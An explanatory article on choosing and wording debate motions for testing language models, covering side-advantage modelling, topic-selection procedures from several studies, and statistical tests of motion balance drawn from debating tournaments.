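# Debate motion sets for testing AI systems: choosing and balancing the propositions

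## What is a debate motion set, and when is a debate's outcome informative?

A debate motion set is a list of propositions, called motions, that researchers give to language models (programs such as GPT-4 that produce text) to argue about before a judge. One debater, PRO, defends the motion and the other, CON, attacks it. The judge, a person or another model, reads the exchange and names a winner. The practice comes from competitive debating, where PRO is called government, proposition or affirmative, and CON is called opposition or negative. Some motions come with a context note, a short text that defines terms or supplies facts, which competitive debaters call an "info slide". A set is fixed if every run of an experiment uses the same version of it.

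A motion is contested when informed people disagree about it and there is no agreed answer to score against. One example is "The penny should stay in circulation". PRO can argue that shops will round prices up once the coin is gone, and CON can argue that a penny costs more to make than it is worth. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) includes this motion, phrased as a question, in a list of 25 topics, alongside school uniforms, fur clothing and the existence of Santa Claus.

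The first model gets the topic and is told to support side 1. The second model reads that speech, rebuts it and argues for side 2, and then each speaks once more. A judge model, GPT-4 in most of the runs, reads the four speeches, scores each side from 1 to 10, considering factors such as clarity, evidence and rebuttal, and picks a winner. The two models then switch sides and debate the topic again, which makes a side-swapped pair. The paper doesn't specify which side answers yes, but side 1 is presumably PRO, because side 2 keeps winning the Santa Claus debate.

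### Four purposes of AI debates

To rank nine models as debaters, Moniri and colleagues ran 50 debates between each pair. They compared the resulting order with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The distance they report between the two rankings works out to a disagreement on 3 of the 36 pairs. Models can also debate people, as in *This House Debates AI*, which reports 100 debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2% of the time.

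Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) instead test the judge. The benchmark in *Debatable Intelligence* assesses language models by how they evaluate debate speeches.

Debate can also bring out a model's opinions. Many models answer with a disclaimer when asked directly about a contested topic, but the points a model concedes or resists in an argument are some evidence of its prior stance, the position it takes on the motion before any debate.

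The remaining purpose is to find out whether debate lets a weaker judge supervise stronger systems. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, in front of a judge who could not read the story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) belong to the same line of work. Such an experiment needs a known-answer question, whose correct answer the experimenter knows and the judge does not, so the penny motion is unsuitable.

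### A model of who wins

Suppose GPT-4 argues CON on the penny motion and beats GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. GPT-4 may have argued better, or CON may have the easier case. Writing down how skill and motion combine to affect the outcome helps separate these explanations.

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses wins and losses to fit a skill score for each debater. The difference between two debaters' scores is the log-odds that the first beats the second. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a debater who wins three debates in four has odds of 3 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), for instance, gives Bradley–Terry scores for eleven models that debated with GPT-4o as the judge.

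In its plain form the model has no place for the motion. One extra term supplies it, much as football statisticians add a term for playing at home:

log-odds that A, as PRO, beats B = skill of A − skill of B + side advantage of the motion

The side advantage is how much the motion favours PRO when the debaters are equally good. It is positive if PRO has the easier case, negative if CON does, and close to zero for a balanced motion. Log-odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

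When two equally skilled debaters meet on a motion with a side advantage of 2, their skills cancel and the log-odds that PRO wins are 2. The odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, so PRO wins about 88% of the time. Anyone who knew the motion could have predicted that without knowing who was debating. On a balanced motion with a skill gap of 0.5, the odds are about 1.65 to 1, and the better debater wins about 62% of the time on either side.

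Many papers, including the one by Khan and colleagues, use the Elo scale from chess instead. It gives the same curve in different units, with every 400 Elo points multiplying the odds by ten. A skill gap of 0.5 is about 87 Elo points, and a side advantage of 2 is about 347.

The formula assumes that a motion gives every debater the same head start, which is doubtful. Khan and colleagues did not assume this. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they had the debaters swap answers and averaged the win rates. They also calculated separate ratings for each debater when arguing the correct answer and when arguing the incorrect one. The correct side had an advantage, which was larger for the more persuasive debaters. This is encouraging for research on supervision, where the hope is that the truth is easier to argue for, but any such head start complicates a ranking of debaters.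 A debater's own views can matter too, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports. A side's advantage therefore depends on the particular debaters and judge, and a single number per motion is an approximation.

### What "informative" means

A debate's result is informative about skill if different debaters would probably have produced a different result. The formula shows how quickly results stop being informative as a motion becomes more lopsided. Each entry below is PRO's chance of winning.

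| Side advantage | PRO weaker by 2 | PRO weaker by 0.5 | Equal skill | PRO stronger by 0.5 | PRO stronger by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 88% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 | 88% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

In the top row, replacing a much stronger PRO with a much weaker one lowers PRO's chance of winning from 88% to 12%. In the bottom row, PRO still wins nearly nine debates in ten after the same replacement. The stronger debater is the favourite on both sides only if the skill gap exceeds the side advantage.

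A single debate is too little evidence to rank two closely matched models, even on a fair motion. Suppose either A is better than B by 0.5 or B is better than A by 0.5, and A wins as PRO. On a balanced motion, A would win 62% of the time if it were the better debater and 38% if it were the worse, so the win is about 1.6 times as likely if A is better. If PRO has a side advantage of 2, those figures become 92% and 82%, and the ratio falls to about 1.13, which makes the win almost no evidence that A is better.

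If A loses on the lopsided motion, the result is an upset, which is about 2.4 times as likely if B is the better debater. That is stronger evidence than either result on the balanced motion could give. But between equal debaters, this upset happens only about once in eight debates, and the other seven provide almost no evidence about who is better. Statisticians average over the two outcomes with the quantity *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is PRO's chance of winning. It measures how precisely a debate locates the skill gap, and it is 0.25 when the chances are even and about 0.105 when *p* is 88%. So for comparing debaters of nearly equal skill, a debate on a motion with side advantage 2 provides about 42% as much information as a debate on a balanced one. At side advantage 4, the figure is about 7%.

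These calculations are optimistic because they are based on a known side advantage, and experimenters usually don't know it. If A always argues PRO and keeps winning, A may be skilful or the motion may favour PRO, and repeating the debate with the same sides can't show which. Debating each motion twice, with the sides swapped, removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't recover all the information lost when a motion favours one side.

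Mismatches between contestants also make ratings less precise. *RankJudge* (2026), which rates models as judges rather than as debaters, reports a margin of 80 points either way for its top judge's Elo score, compared with just under 50 for judges in the middle of the table. It attributes this to the strongest and weakest judges winning or losing most of their matches decisively. Such matches show who is ahead but are poor evidence of by how much.

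Real debates on the penny topic show the same problem. Moniri and colleagues also had models debate copies of themselves, twice per topic. This removes any skill gap, so any pattern in the results comes from the motion, the speaking order, the judge or chance. Llama-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each debated the penny topic against themselves twice, and side 2 won all eight debates. If the topic were balanced and the debates independent (two runs of one model on nearly the same prompts may not be), side 2 would win all eight about once in 256 tries. When GPT-3.5 debated GPT-4 on the penny topic, side 2 again won both times, once with each model. GPT-4 did therefore win a debate, as in the imagined case above, but its win was no evidence that it was the better debater.

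The penny is not unusual on this list. When Llama-2-7b debated itself twice on each of the 25 topics, the same side won both debates on 24 of them. When GPT-4 did the same, one side won both on 21. Speaking order could explain some of this, since side 1 always opens and side 2 always has the last word. But it cannot explain all of it, because 14 of Llama-2-7b's 24 repeated results went to side 1 and 10 went to side 2.

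### Split opinion, equal winnability and the power to separate debaters

People who look for a "balanced" motion often have different properties in mind, and a motion can have one of them without the others.

Opinion is split on a motion if many informed people hold each view, which a survey can establish without a debate. A motion is equally winnable, meaning it has a side advantage of zero, if PRO wins about half the time when equally good debaters argue it before the judge in question. A motion can separate debaters if a good debater usually beats a poor one on it.

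A motion that divides public opinion can still produce one-sided debates. Legislatures and voters are divided over whether medical aid in dying should be legal, but side 1 won all eight debates that the same four models held against themselves on this motion. A survey counts the conclusions people have reached through their values, their religion or their experience of hospitals. The judge is supposed to weigh the debaters' speeches, and may have leanings of its own, so there is no reason to expect the split in wins to match the split in opinion. A motion can also be equally winnable for both sides without dividing the public. Hardly anyone has a view on whether a town should renumber its bus routes, but two competent debaters arguing opposite sides might well win equally often.

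Equal winnability is also compatible with having no power to separate debaters at all. Consider the motion "Heads is a better call than tails". PRO should win half the time, and so should CON, but there is nothing to say for either side, and the best debater in the world can do little better than the worst. The formula given earlier cannot represent this motion, because it lets skill count equally everywhere. A small repair is to multiply the skill gap by a weight that belongs to the motion:

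log-odds that A, as PRO, beats B = weight × (skill of A − skill of B) + side advantage

Test theorists, who face the same issue with exam questions, call this weight the item's discrimination. If neither side has an advantage, a debater who is better by 2 wins 88% of the time when the weight is 1 and 60% when it is 0.2. The coin motion has a weight of roughly zero. To find out whether a motion separates debaters, it has to be argued by debaters of different skill, because the weight multiplies the skill gap, which is zero between equals.

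A lopsided motion can still separate debaders whose skill differs enough. On medical aid in dying, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 from both sides, even though side 1 won every debate between equals. On the penny, GPT-4 beat Vicuna-13b, a small open model, from both sides, but it did not beat GPT-3.5 from both sides. That is roughly what one would expect if side 2's advantage on the penny is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Over the whole list, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 from both sides on 14 topics, and on 10 topics side 2 won whichever model held it. The remaining topic, whether obesity is a disease, counts in the paper as a double win for GPT-3.5, although the judge's scores in one of the two debates favour GPT-4 by 9 to 7.

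Of the topics on the list, whether a college education is worth it looks closest to what a ranking needs. Each side won four of the eight debates between equally matched models, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 from both sides. GPT-4 would win both debates a quarter of the time if the judge were tossing a coin, so it helps to check other pairs of models. Llama-2-70b also beat the smaller Llama-2-7b from both sides, but Llama-3-70b, which ranks above both of them, only drew with Llama-2-7b.

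## How are suitable motions chosen and worded?

Whoever sets a new motion has to guess its side advantage, because nobody has debated it yet. Competitive debaters have had a lot of practice at this. At a university tournament, a few senior judges write all the motions and every team debates the same one at the same time, so a bad guess can spoil an hour for more than a hundred people.

Much of their advice concerns British Parliamentary debating, the format of the world championship. Each side has two teams of two speakers. The opening teams speak first, and the closing teams must add arguments of their own. Each speech lasts seven minutes. Teams learn the motion fifteen minutes before the debate and prepare without coaches or the internet.

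### What debaters look for in a motion

The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual*, which a group of senior judges first compiled for the 2015 championship, includes a checklist of seven questions for motion setters. The first is about balance, which the manual defines as both sides being equally able to win. Having the same number of arguments on each side, or one powerful argument on each, isn't enough. The manual warns that setters who like a motion tend to tell themselves it is fair because there is "an answer" to its strongest argument. Setters should also ask whether teams will think of that answer, how easily teams can explain it and what the other side can say in reply.

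The penny motion shows why. CON points out that a penny costs more to make than it is worth. PRO can answer that a coin changes hands many times, so comparing its face value with the cost of making it is a mistake. PRO's answer is reasonable but takes several sentences to explain, while CON's point takes only one.

A motion should also be balanced at every skill level in the tournament. Some motions are even between novices but lopsided between experienced debaters, and others are the reverse. When both debaters improve by the same amount, their skills still cancel in the formula for who wins, but the side advantage can change.

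The next two questions are whether a motion has enough depth and whether it is accessible. The closing teams still need something new and substantial to say after four speeches from the opening teams. The compilers expect debaters to follow the news, but a motion on a specialised subject favours whichever team happens to know about it.

PRO's opening team has to explain what the motion means and how any policy in it would work. The compilers advise against motions that need so much explanation that PRO has little time left to argue. They also advise against motions that are balanced only if both sides notice a crucial point that isn't obvious. Debates on these motions are erratic, because a team that misses it has almost no chance.

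The sixth question is whether a better alternative to the motion is available. Suppose the motion is "Cities should ban private cars from their centres". CON can propose a congestion charge instead of defending today's traffic. If the charge would bring most of the benefits of a ban with few of the drawbacks, CON's case is much easier than it looks when the ban is compared only with the present.

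The last question is whether the motion is likely to be egregiously offensive. The compilers don't want to put any subject off limits, but they ask setters to remember that some speakers will have lived through what they are debating. A motion that makes people argue that abortion is murder may force a speaker who has had an abortion to make that case.

The compilers don't claim that every motion that passes all seven checks is good, or that every motion that fails is bad. For instance, a difficult motion may suit the final rounds, where only the best teams remain.

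Shengwu Li, an economist and experienced motion setter, suggests some more concrete tests in *Advice for new CAs setting motions* (2012). (A CA is a chief adjudicator, one of the senior judges who write the motions.) Li drafts dozens of motions for each tournament and expects fewer than a quarter to survive. Ideally, pairs of debaters of different ability prepare both sides of each draft. At a minimum, Li wants the setters to check that:

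- someone who reads the mainstream news would know what the debate is about
- each side has at least five distinct and persuasive arguments that non-specialists could think of
- neither side has a "silver bullet", an argument so strong that it has no effective answer
- experienced debaters who cared only about winning would split roughly evenly over which side to take
- in early rounds, an incompetent opening team can't easily ruin the debate for the closing team
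- an opening team can't break the debate with a sneaky definition or policy.

Five arguments per side is a minimum for depth, and Li adds that it is sometimes too few. In a 2014 Monash Debating Review essay on setting motions, Stephen Llano reports that many chief adjudicators use a five-argument test to look for side bias. The test seems poorly suited to this, because a motion with five good arguments for PRO and five excellent ones for CON would pass.

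The fourth test comes closest to measuring side advantage. A debater who wants to keep the penny may still prefer to argue CON if that side looks easier to win. So if four debaters in five prefer CON, that is some evidence that CON has the easier case. But their preference is a forecast, so its value depends on how well they can predict the debate.

Li also warns setters against trusting their own experience of a motion. A setter who has thought about a subject for months may know a very strong case for PRO that no team will find in fifteen minutes. The setter should judge the balance by the arguments that good debaters without special knowledge would find in that time.

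### Which criteria change when models debate

Accessibility matters less when both debaters are large language models. Their training text covers the US debt ceiling, the economics of coins and most other subjects that people argue about, so the result of a debate on a specialised motion depends less on who happens to know the subject than it would with two students. This doesn't hold for events after their training ended. In *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) dealt with differences in information by giving two debating systems the same web search tool. The judge has to understand the motion too, and members of the public may not understand one on central bank digital currency even if the debaters do.

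Models' wide knowledge also weakens one objection to unfamiliar motions. Llano criticises "This House would randomly assign official first names at birth" because debaters have no public discussion of the idea to draw on. In a test of models, this could be useful, since neither debater can recite a familiar case. But skill at defending randomly assigned names may be a poor guide to skill on issues that people dispute.

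The depth a motion needs depends on the number and length of the speeches. A debate between two models has no closing teams, so the tests that protect those teams don't apply. In the debates that Wang and colleagues ran, each side gives an opening and a rebuttal, with a budget of 520 words each, and a closing speech with a budget of 260. Five arguments would get about 100 words each in a 520-word speech, so a motion with five good arguments a side offers plenty of material, and choosing among them becomes part of the skill. A debate with ten turns a side would need a deeper motion, or the later speeches would repeat the earlier ones.

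Definitions are more of a problem when models debate than in British Parliamentary debating, where CON can stand up during PRO's speech and ask what PRO means. In the format that Moniri and colleagues used, each model speaks twice, and CON has to reply to its own reading of PRO's speech. By the time PRO has cleared up a misunderstanding, CON has one speech left. Explanations also use up a fixed word allowance. If PRO spends 200 of its 520 words on how a scheme would work, it has 320 left to argue for it. Going over the allowance is risky too. Wang and colleagues, for example, turned the speeches into audio and cut off whatever ran past the time limit.

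Li mentions that vague wording also helps PRO because PRO chooses a meaning in advance, while CON has to divide its preparation among several possible meanings. This doesn't affect a model that writes its first speech after reading PRO's, since it has no preparation to divide. But TreeDebater, a system built by Wang and colleagues, maps out claims for both sides before the debate, along with the likely attacks on them and the replies to those attacks. If PRO chose an unexpected meaning, much of that work would be wasted.

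Balancing motions for every skill level is harder in AI testing than in tournaments. Tournament setters know roughly who will compete, whereas people who reuse a motion set may apply it to models far stronger than any they had when they chose the motions.

Offensive motions are still worth avoiding when models debate, but now to protect the human judges and raters who read the speeches. A model that hedges or refuses when assigned an offensive position may also lose for reasons that have little to do with debating skill.

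### From a pool of candidates to a final list

Researchers who need motions often collect a large pool from debate websites and then cut it down. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in unusual detail. Participants had short online debates with another person or GPT-4, and the researchers measured how far each participant's opinion moved. The candidate topics came from ProCon.org, from practice lists published by the National Speech & Debate Association, and from a research collection of online debates.

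A candidate motion had to meet four criteria. Every participant should understand it easily and be able to think quickly of reasons for both PRO and CON. It should be broad enough for people to focus on the aspects that matter to them, and it should be non-trivial and divide opinion.

These criteria excluded the question of whether the US Senate should keep the filibuster, which the researchers considered too technical, and the question of whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, because arguing about it takes data and research. Two language models could debate the filibuster without much trouble, but the climate question would still be unsuitable because scientists have an answer to it, so it isn't contested.

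This left 60 topics. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then rated each topic from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed with it (A), how much they knew about it (K) and how debatable it was (D). All the workers were in the United States, since most of the topics concerned American issues. The researchers included a nonsensical question, "Should people work twenty months per year?", to catch workers who weren't paying attention. They replaced anyone who failed this check until they had 20 workers for every topic.

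From the ratings they calculated four scores per topic:

- strength, S = average of |3 − A|
- unanimousness, U = |number of workers with A above 3 − number of workers with A below 3|
- knowledge, K = average of the knowledge ratings
- debatableness, D = average of the debatableness ratings

Strength measures how far opinions lie from the neutral rating of 3, in either direction, and runs from 0 to 2. Unanimousness is the size of the majority, and with 20 workers it runs from 0 to 20. Some invented ratings show how the two scores differ.

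| Ratings by 20 workers | Strength | Unanimousness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 strongly agree, 10 strongly disagree | 2 | 0 |
| 10 agree, 10 disagree | 1 | 0 |
| 20 neutral | 0 | 0 |
| 14 agree, 6 disagree | 1 | 8 |
| 20 agree | 1 | 20 |

The researchers first dropped the 10 topics with the highest unanimousness, then the 20 of the remaining 50 with the lowest debatableness. They sorted the last 30 by strength into three groups of ten. Whether the penny should stay in circulation fell into the low-strength group, the use of animals in research into the middle group, and race in college admissions into the high-strength group. The researchers did not use the knowledge score to select topics.

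Both cuts go by rank, so whether a topic survived depended on the other topics in the pool. The rankings are also somewhat noisy. If the public were evenly split on a topic and nobody were neutral, a sample of 20 would still divide 14 to 6, or more unevenly, about one time in nine. And as the third row shows, a topic on which nobody has an opinion gets the same unanimousness score as one that divides people into two strongly opposed camps. A contested motion has to divide informed people, so it would have made sense to use the knowledge ratings to check whether opinion was still split among the workers who said they knew the subject.

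Wang and colleagues collected 52 motions from sources that included the debate website Open to Debate, the opinion section of the *New York Times* and earlier work on debating systems. They had two expert debaters, rather than survey respondents, rate how polarized each motion was from 1 to 5, and kept 13 of the less polarized ones. These include "Congress should abolish the debt ceiling", "Developed countries should impose a fat tax" and a motion on whether couples should share the cost of dates equally.

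The researchers probably avoided polarized motions because of how they decided the winner. Audience members voted before and after each debate, and the side that gained more votes won. People with entrenched views would seldom change their votes. Even so, the researchers found that once both systems argued reasonably well, the audience seemed to vote by its own beliefs about the motion. In a comparison on seven of the motions, CON always won on three and PRO always won on one, whichever system argued that side.

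This is weaker evidence of lopsided motions than it sounds, because the two systems debated each motion only twice, once from each side. If every debate had been a coin toss, the same side would have won both debates on about half the motions, so four out of seven is about what chance would produce.

The third procedure was meant to find subjects that ordinary people could discuss at length. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had participants argue with a chatbot for at least ten minutes and tracked how both sides' positions shifted. They drew candidate topics from debate archives, lists of issues for Model United Nations conferences, newspaper commentary and discussion sites such as Reddit and Quora. They then removed topics that were too technical, out of date, one-sided or purely factual.

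Next they gave each remaining topic a "life relevance index" from 0 to 5, based on whether most people have experience of the subject or opinions about it, how often it comes up in daily life and whether it involves values such as fairness or personal well-being. "Should AI be used to grade student essays?" scored 5, while "Should NATO admit Ukraine?" scored 2. The researchers rewrote the shortlisted topics as everyday scenarios. Finally, they checked the list for variety and cultural neutrality and adjusted the wording wherever one side seemed much stronger, ending up with 50 topics. They don't report the size of the original pool or the score a topic needed, so another team couldn't repeat the selection exactly.

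### Why these ratings don't measure winnability

Unanimousness measures how evenly opinion is split, strength measures how strongly people feel, and debatableness measures how easy they expect it to be to debate the topic. A polarization rating presumably combines the first two, since people on a polarized issue are both divided and sure of their views. The life relevance index measures how closely a subject relates to people's lives.

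Selecting for one of these can mean selecting against another. Suppose half the public strongly supports a motion and the other half strongly opposes it. Its unanimousness is zero, so it would pass Salvi and colleagues' first cut. An expert would call it highly polarized, so Wang and colleagues would probably drop it. If nearly everyone mildly supported the motion, the first cut would probably remove it and Wang and colleagues would probably keep it. Each procedure may suit its own experiment, but passing one doesn't show that a motion is balanced.

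The four survey scores can't show which side has the easier case. If the workers had rated "Should the penny be abolished?" instead of "Should the penny stay in circulation?", someone who gave the original question a 5 would presumably have given the new one a 1, and a 4 would have become a 2. Strength and unanimousness would stay the same, because both formulas discard the direction of opinion. There is no obvious reason for the knowledge and debatableness ratings to change either. But PRO and CON would have swapped cases, so a side advantage of 2 would have become −2. At most, the scores could hint at the size of the side advantage. Keeping the direction of opinion would show only which conclusion more people already hold, and that conclusion may not be the easier one to argue for.

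Debatableness sounds more promising, but each worker gave a single rating to the whole motion, so a motion with a very strong case for PRO and a weak one for CON could get the same score as a motion with two decent cases. It would be better to ask about each side separately, or to ask experienced debaters Li's question about which side they would choose if they only wanted to win. Either approach would at least indicate whether the motion favours PRO or CON.

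A motion can pass a careful survey and still produce one-sided debates. The penny question survived both of Salvi and colleagues' cuts, yet side 2 won every time one of Moniri and colleagues' models debated it against itself. The survey didn't ensure balanced debates with those models and that judge, though the question may still be balanced when people debate it.

Only one step in the three procedures was meant to balance the cases for each side. In their final review, Jiang and colleagues reworded topics with one much stronger side, but the reviewers had to judge the balance by reading. Measuring it directly requires holding debates between comparable opponents and counting the wins, which is why tournaments run statistical tests on their win records.

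### Naming the actor, the action and the comparison

One of Wang and colleagues' motions is "It is time to welcome an A.I. Tutor in the classroom". PRO could take this to mean that teachers should be free to let pupils practise fractions with a chatbot, which is hard to oppose, while CON could take it to mean that software should replace teachers, which is hard to defend. If each side argues its own version, the judge has to decide what the motion means before deciding who argued better.

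A motion is clearer when it names both the actor and the action. "State secondary schools should welcome an AI tutor in the classroom" names the actor, so the debaters know whose decision it is and that universities and private tutors are irrelevant. But "welcome" could mean allow, buy or require. "State secondary schools should use an AI tutor for one mathematics lesson a week" also names the action.

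It is still unclear whether pupils would otherwise have a lesson with a teacher or no lesson at all. Naming the comparison settles this: "State secondary schools should replace one teacher-led mathematics lesson a week with a session with an AI tutor, rather than keep every lesson teacher-led." The last clause also deals with the World Universities Debating Championships question about better alternatives. Without it, CON could propose offering the AI tutor after school, in addition to the usual lessons, and win without defending the present arrangement.

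A repaired motion is in effect a new one and needs checking from the beginning, because the new wording may not be balanced. The change removes PRO's easiest interpretation and CON's easiest target, and it is hard to say in advance which side loses more. The motion is also narrower, which leaves less to argue about. Salvi and colleagues rejected a question about whether America's energy infrastructure could cope with hotter temperatures partly because it was too specific.

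According to Li, a motion should be concise and precise and have exactly one legitimate interpretation. He advises against terms such as "nationalism" and "progressive legislation", whose meaning even academics dispute. Loaded words are a separate problem. Another of Wang and colleagues' motions proposes that schools ban "certain inappropriate books". Calling the books inappropriate concedes much of PRO's case, and "certain" lets PRO pick the books that are hardest to defend. The wording "Secondary school libraries should remove novels that contain explicit sex scenes" leaves CON something to argue for, although the debaters may still disagree about what counts as explicit.

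Rewriting a motion can change what each side has to argue, even if the new language is neutral. Jiang and colleagues turned "Should public transport be free?" into a scenario in which the reader's city plans to pay for free travel by raising parking fees. The scenario names an actor and an action, and its wording favours neither side. But PRO no longer has to explain where the money would come from, and CON can now argue on behalf of people who can't get to work without a car.

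The scenario and the question should also be about the same decision. In another of their topics, a parent-teacher association promotes subsidised GPS watches for pupils, but the question is whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers. CON could reasonably argue that the association may promote whatever it likes but the school should stay out of it, which would shift the debate away from whether tracking children is wise.

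When a topic is phrased as a question, as Moniri and colleagues' topics are, it can be unclear which side is answering yes. A declarative sentence that PRO defends and CON attacks avoids this problem, but it can still leave unclear how much PRO has to prove. For example, "AI will lead to the decline of human creative arts", also from Wang and colleagues' list, could require PRO to show that decline is certain or only that it is likely. Some researchers write each side's burden of proof into the motion, as in *When Two LLMs Debate*.

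### Whether to add a context note

Definitions that would make a motion too long can go into a context note. For the motion on mathematics lessons, the note might define an AI tutor as a program that sets exercises, marks them and answers questions while a teacher supervises the room. At the world championship, debaters who don't know a word in the motion can ask one of the setters what it means, but they can't ask for other help. Models in an automated experiment usually have nobody to ask, so the setter has to define unclear words in advance.

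Debaters disagree about whether a note should also supply facts. In volume 11 of the Monash Debate Review, Llano opposed such notes in "The Disinformation slide", and Li defended them in "Sometimes the Facts Matter".

In an essay on setting motions in the Monash Debating Review, Llano welcomes the wider range of subjects that background notes have made possible. But he thinks a paragraph of facts can't make debaters familiar with a controversy, because they also need to know why people disagree about it and who is involved. Without this knowledge, he argues, speakers treat the note as proof and fall back on stock arguments about rights or the duties of the state.

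Llano gives the example of a tournament in Vienna where the organisers showed a long video about British bombing of German cities at the end of the Second World War. The motion was that British schoolchildren should be taught that their country committed war crimes. Debaters learned about the bombing from the video, but not how historians, teachers or others had argued about what to teach. Llano would rather setters check, before choosing a motion, that interested people can find public arguments on it outside academic journals and that the controversy is reasonably current. He also wants setters to make sure that they are neither showing off their own interests nor underestimating the debaters.

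Li later wrote a defence of notes, but his 2012 advice is that setters should use them sparingly, keep them short and include only what teams absolutely need to take part. Teams are under stress just before a debate, and some will try to copy everything down. Long notes also help teams who know the setters well enough to guess the motion from them. Li and Llano both object to long notes, but they seem to disagree about subjects that debaters could argue about well if they had one or two missing facts. A short note makes that debate possible and stops it from rewarding teams who already knew the facts. On Llano's view, a subject that depends on such a note is probably too far from public discussion to make a good debate.

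Li's practical objections mostly don't apply to language models, which don't have to copy anything down and don't know the setter. Llano's objection is less serious for old controversies, because the models' training text contains the arguments as well as the facts. It applies in full to an event that happened after training. Unless the debaters can search the web, the note may be all they know about it, and both will probably treat the note as beyond dispute.

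A factual note can also change the side advantage, especially if the judge reads it. Suppose a note for the penny motion mentions that a penny costs more to make than it is worth. This establishes as fact, before the debate starts, a point that CON would otherwise have to introduce and PRO could question. A seemingly harmless note that shops would round cash totals to the nearest five cents, up or down, undermines PRO's argument that prices would go up.

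## How can one tell whether a motion is balanced?

Even when equally good debaters argue a balanced motion, PRO and CON seldom win the same number of debates, just as 20 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly ten heads. So an experimenter who counts wins has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

Debating tournaments have plenty of these records. Many tournaments use Tabbycat, a program that pairs the teams and stores the results. It can also publish a page that shows how often each side won on each motion and grades the motion's balance.

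### Testing the wins

Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* describe how the grading works. The program assumes that the motion is fair, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, and measures how badly the results fit that assumption with a chi-squared test. In *n* debates, a fair motion should give each side *n*/2 wins. For each side, the test squares the difference between actual and expected wins and divides by the expected wins. Adding the two results gives chi-squared, which simplifies to:

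chi-squared = (PRO wins − CON wins)² / number of debates

One tournament's *Motion Statistics* page shows that PRO won 2 debates and CON won 13 on a motion regretting the eastern enlargement of the European Union, so chi-squared is 11²/15, or 8.07. Under the null hypothesis that the motion is fair, a standard *𝜒2 TABLE* gives a 50% probability that chi-squared exceeds 0.455, 10% that it exceeds 2.706, 5% that it exceeds 3.841 and 1% that it exceeds 6.635. Since 8.07 is above 6.635, a fair motion would produce such a lopsided record less than 1% of the time, and Tabbycat labels the motion "imbalanced at 1% level".

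Another tournament's *Motion Statistics* page has a less certain case, a motion regretting the rise of ghost kitchens, which cook only for delivery. PRO won 3 debates and CON won 10. Chi-squared is 49/13, or 3.77, which is significant at the 10% level but not quite at the 5% level.

Most researchers choose one significance level in advance, usually 5%, and either reject the null hypothesis or don't. Tabbycat tries a range of levels and reports the strictest one at which it can still reject fairness. The documentation describes this as "a little off-book", but a single level wouldn't indicate how unbalanced a motion was. In published records the labels run from 50% to 0.1%. A motion is labelled "probably balanced" if the test can't reject fairness even at the 50% level, and "balance inconclusive" if it has fewer than ten results.

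The 50% label is misleading. A third tournament's *Motion Statistics* page applies it to a motion on reviving the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance. PRO won 20 of the debates and CON won 27, so chi-squared is 49/47, or 1.04. A fair motion would produce a gap of seven or more wins in 47 debates more than three times in ten, so the record is hardly evidence against the motion. About half of all fair motions will have a chi-squared above 0.455 by luck, so Tabbycat will call about half of them imbalanced at some level.

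Chi-squared is also an approximation, and it makes uneven results from a small number of debates look less likely than they are. For the ghost kitchens motion, it puts the chance of such an uneven record at 5.2%, but the exact chance is 9.2%. Thirteen debates can go 8,192 ways. PRO wins three or fewer in 378 of them and CON wins three or fewer in another 378, which makes 756 in 8,192. The exact calculation is better for a few dozen debates or fewer.

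Even a convincing rejection doesn't show that the motion caused the imbalance. According to Tabbycat's documentation, the verdict applies only to "this tournament and this draw", since the stronger teams may have happened to argue CON. The tournament's page also lists the enlargement motion, with the same wording, for the previous round, where PRO won 9 debates and CON won 6. Few tournaments would set a motion twice in a row, so one entry may be a mistake. If both are correct, the combined record is 11 to 19, and chi-squared falls to 2.13, which isn't significant even at the 10% level. According to Tabbycat's *Change Log*, the program has combined results for reused motions since October 2021, but this page lists the two rounds separately.

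### Testing the vetoes

In some formats, the organisers offer three motions in each round, and each team vetoes one, already knowing which side it will argue. Tabbycat's veto analysis assumes that a team vetoes the motion it considers worst for its own side, so PRO and CON should veto a motion about equally often if they expect it to be fair. Tabbycat applies the same chi-squared test to vetoes as to wins.

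Vetoes and debate results can give different answers. PRO teams vetoed the ghost kitchens motion 13 times and CON teams 14 times (chi-squared 0.04), so the teams apparently thought it was balanced, but CON won 10 of the 13 debates on it. At the same tournament, PRO teams vetoed a motion regretting the export of Western urban planning to developing cities 9 times and CON teams 4 times, yet PRO won 12 of the 15 debates on it.

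The *Motion Statistics* page for the 2015 Australasian championship lists a motion regretting Iraq's policy of paying citizens to kill terrorist militants. CON teams vetoed it 22 times and PRO teams 4 times, so teams clearly expected PRO to have the easier case, but CON won 10 of the 14 debates. The imbalance in vetoes is significant at the 0.1% level, while the imbalance in wins just misses the 10% level, so luck could more easily explain the wins than the vetoes.

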